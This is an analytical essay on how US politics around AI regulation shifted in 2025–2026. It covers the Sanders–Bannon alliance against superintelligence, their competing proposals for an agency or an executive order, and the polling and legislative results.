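In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. They included Bannon, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. People with very different politics could sign because the statement did not name anyone to enforce the prohibition.

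In March 2026 the institute issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a longer list of 33 principles. According to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), a post on a small website, the declaration grew out of a private meeting in New Orleans in January, and its supporters included the AFL-CIO, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

Many on the left were still reluctant to take powerful AI seriously. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argued in February that the movement had persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore the technology all at once. This is too sweeping, since the AI Now Institute had published detailed proposals for regulating AI. But it does describe people who thought the word "intelligence" was mostly marketing, and who would probably see warnings about extinction as marketing too.

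In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that the prevailing view in the White House was instead that light regulation would win the race with China. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, a conservative group called Humans First organised the appeal, and the signatories wanted an executive order making the tests compulsory. One signatory, Jason Van Beek, worked for the Future of Life Institute, so the safety movement was helping to build support on the right as well as benefiting from it.

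### What Sanders and Bannon said

The Future of Life Institute also organised the assembly. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that several hundred people came. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the participants included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, clergy of several denominations, and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

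Sanders said AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and compared its development to racing towards a cliff. "Regulating AI is not a progressive issue. It is not a conservative issue," he said, according to Curi. He also challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, to oppose candidates who wanted strong rules. Earlier that month, when he first proposed a ban on superintelligence, he had said humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that this put him on the side of the "doomers", while others still thought doomerism was another form of hype for the industry.

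Bannon, who had praised Lina Khan's antitrust work, also called the companies' leaders oligarchs, saying Americans were "not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". He had criticized Trump's approach to AI, but Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) reports that he blamed the technology companies for the president's unwillingness to regulate. Sanders called Trump's own "ignorance" on AI "truly embarrassing".

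### An agency or an executive order

Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, described the two men's proposals as far apart.

| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who should act? | Congress, with Trump negotiating abroad | The president, because Congress is too slow |
| What should happen to advanced AI? | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced development | Compulsory tests and approval before release |
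| Who should enforce it? | A new cabinet-level agency | The existing executive branch |
| What about China? | A treaty with Xi Jinping | No American chips or technology |

Sanders wrote his bill with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

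The scope of the ban depends on which humans the first definition compares models with. Today's best models might already match an average adult at a broad range of tasks, so by that standard the ban would cover products that people use every day. It would probably not cover most current models if the comparison is with the best expert in each field. The wording on easy modification matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them.

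Development of other advanced AI would stop until the new agency was running and had written its rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*.

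A company seems unlikely to lobby for a law that could dissolve it, but the pause is more open to the charge of regulatory capture. If OpenAI were allowed to keep selling its best model while a startup six months behind was barred from training one to match it, the startup would lose its chance to catch up and OpenAI would keep its customers. The agency could avoid this by letting newcomers build models no more capable than those already on sale, though more companies would then be building models that pose whatever dangers the existing ones do. The companies would at least not need the antitrust exemption that Amodei's plan probably required, because the government would order the pause.

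Bannon's approach could work faster. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June shows how quickly the executive branch can stop a company. But the next president could cancel an executive order on the first day in office. A bigger difficulty was that Trump disagreed. Two days before the assembly, he had said that "negative forces" were raising the subject and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

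House Speaker Mike Johnson objected that China would overtake the United States if Congress imposed a moratorium. Sanders responded that Trump should negotiate a treaty with Xi at a summit the following week, while Bannon proposed to "quarantine" American AI from China before regulating it at home. A treaty needs some way to check whether China is complying, and a chip embargo might not slow China enough, given that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had come close to the leading American ones that summer. Pursuing both at once would also be difficult, because China would have little reason to sign a treaty with a government that was cutting it off, unless the United States was willing to lift the embargo in exchange.

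### How distrust changed sides

People who distrust AI companies can draw different conclusions from a chief executive's warning of catastrophe, depending on whether they believe the danger is real. To those who think it is imaginary, the warning looks like a bid for customers or a protected market, and it makes sense to ignore it. Those who think catastrophe is possible take the warning as an admission that the business is reckless and should be stopped. Between 2023 and 2026, many critics changed their minds about the danger but not about the companies.

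In 2026 the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic gave Sanders and Bannon reasons to call for curbs on AI. Sanders's office argued that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words" and presented the bill as a way to hold them to their statements. The complaint was fair about the pace of development, since no company had slowed down. It overlooked Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, although critics had good reasons to doubt how much that would achieve.

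The change also affected how people remembered earlier disputes. Andreessen Horowitz had attacked the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047 as a "kill switch". In September 2026, Ali and the left-wing journalist David Sirota discussed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of a bill to make such switches compulsory (*How Democrats Helped Unleash The AI Tech Bros*, Ali, 2026). They treated the veto as a favour to the industry and as evidence of capture.

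*I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) gave the fullest statement of the new argument. It appeared on 14 November on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Its author had managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and was by then an adviser to the Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

The argument has four steps:

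1. Any rule that meaningfully reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also reduce the companies' profits.
2. Companies that have sold shares to the public exist mainly to increase profits.
3. Anthropic and OpenAI will therefore oppose any rule strong enough to matter.
4. Safety advocates should fight them as unions and the populist left have fought other corporations, and should expect the fight to last decades.

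The author cites Anthropic's draft federal bill as evidence that the company put business before humanity, and says its reputation as the responsible developer may be a "hollow branding exercise". The essay also treats job losses, denied health benefits and chatbots in schools as part of the same struggle, arguing that such harms leave society less able to withstand a catastrophe.

The first step of the argument is the weakest, because a coordinated slowdown or a costly audit could raise the largest companies' profits, as critics of Amodei's plan and of safety rules had argued. The argument works better for a ban on superintelligence, which would take away the product the companies most hope to sell.

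If followed strictly, the third step could also lead advocates to reject useful laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, as did labour groups and a campaign against concentrated economic power. If a company's support proved that a rule was worthless, all of them would have been wrong to back it.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a federal bill that would preempt state AI laws. Leicht recounts in *the flood* that prominent safety groups called this preemption the worst kind of industry capture, a charge Marc Andreessen had once made against the safety movement. One of these groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. LawAI, by contrast, had praised the draft with reservations.

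Leicht argues more broadly against this strategy in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argues that a mass movement would be prone to simplistic slogans and unworkable proposals, and that people might come to see genuine public support for safety as manufactured by paid organisers. The advertisements against Trahan support the first worry. But a careful policy group with no voters behind it has little influence to counter companies that spend millions on elections, and Leicht's advice does less to solve that problem.

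### The conservative objection

Other conservatives saw the alarm of September 2026 as an old trick. Mollie Hemingway, editor-in-chief of the magazine The Federalist, said that those behind it wanted control after Trump left office, to censor opponents and "keep anybody else out for decades to come". LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, published her remarks on the day of the assembly and accused Democrats of inciting panic. At Georgetown University the same day, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson voiced his own suspicion of the companies' requests.

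Hemingway combined the barrier argument with the complaint about speech that had drawn many conservatives to antitrust. The claim about motives fits Bannon poorly, since he wanted Trump himself to take control of the approvals. It also fits Sanders's bill poorly, because banning the most ambitious AI products would hurt the leading developers first.

Her worry about future presidents is more serious. An official who can refuse to approve a model could make approval depend on how the model answers political questions. Democrats might use that power to suppress conservative opinions. The FTC's proposal on ideological bias in chatbots, which came from Trump's appointees, suggests that Republicans might also use it for political ends. A law could reduce the danger by limiting reviewers to specified hazards, such as biological weapons, and letting companies challenge refusals in court. The executive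 order Bannon proposes would provide less protection, because a later president could widen the test without Congress.

### What the polls show

Gallup asked 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

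Because the question mentioned a trade-off, the result is more impressive than if respondents had only been asked whether AI should be safe. But the question combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen bank details would have chosen the rules too. It also didn't cover a pause, a licence or a new agency, and the survey was more than a year old by the time of the assembly.

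Sanders cited a later Quinnipiac poll in a Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. The poll found that 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and only 5% thought the people and organisations leading its development represented their interests.

These are national totals, but 74% is too large to come from one party. Suppose 45% of adults are Republicans or lean Republican. Even if everyone else wanted more regulation, they would account for only 55 of the 74 percentage points. The other 19 would have to come from Republicans and Republican leaners, so at least 42% of that group would have to want more regulation.

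An NBC survey cited in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* found that 46% of Americans had a negative impression of AI and 26% a positive one. The article names Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as possible Republican allies for Sanders. Asked about AI's risks, Hawley put the loss of paying jobs "at the top of the list". A law written to protect jobs might contain no safety tests.

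### Votes and laws

Up to December 2026, the alliance had succeeded mainly in blocking measures. Its clearest victory was the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against the moratorium on state AI laws, which kept those laws in force but created no new safety duty. Democratic governors signed the state laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois. Bargaining with the industry shaped the final California and New York laws more than any agreement between socialists and nationalists did.

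In Congress, the talks on the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill stalled two weeks after the assembly. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, agreed on a Stop Rogue AI Act, but Common Dreams points out that its guidelines for companies using AI agents would be voluntary. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill on federal testing is closer to what Sanders and Bannon each asked for, but it has not become law either.

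The White House moved even less. In May, Bannon and the other signatories had asked for compulsory tests. On 29 September, Trump instead welcomed an accord under which the companies would carry out their own checks.

The assembly may have had more effect on what politicians were willing to say. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had been on the RemedyFest programme with Khan and JD Vance in 2024, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. In October a group called Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

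Progressive groups had also begun to spend money. The Guardrails Alliance's political action committee began its campaign with $250,000 of advertising supporting Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Wimbish reports that Bores's opponents in the AI industry were spending millions. On the right, an observer quoted in WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* doubted that the May letter would change policy by itself, but saw a coalition with money that could fund candidates and speak to church groups.

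Agreement is incomplete even within each camp. New York's democratic socialists all think the AI industry is bad but disagree about why, according to *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists* (Capelouto, 2026). This matters when writing a law, because a socialist who objects mainly to job losses and one who fears a loss of human control could want different agencies with different powers.

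Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 will make hearings on Sanders's proposed agency easier to arrange. Creating the agency over Trump's veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, and therefore many Republican votes. Bannon has so far asked Republicans to support an order from the president, not a new federal department.
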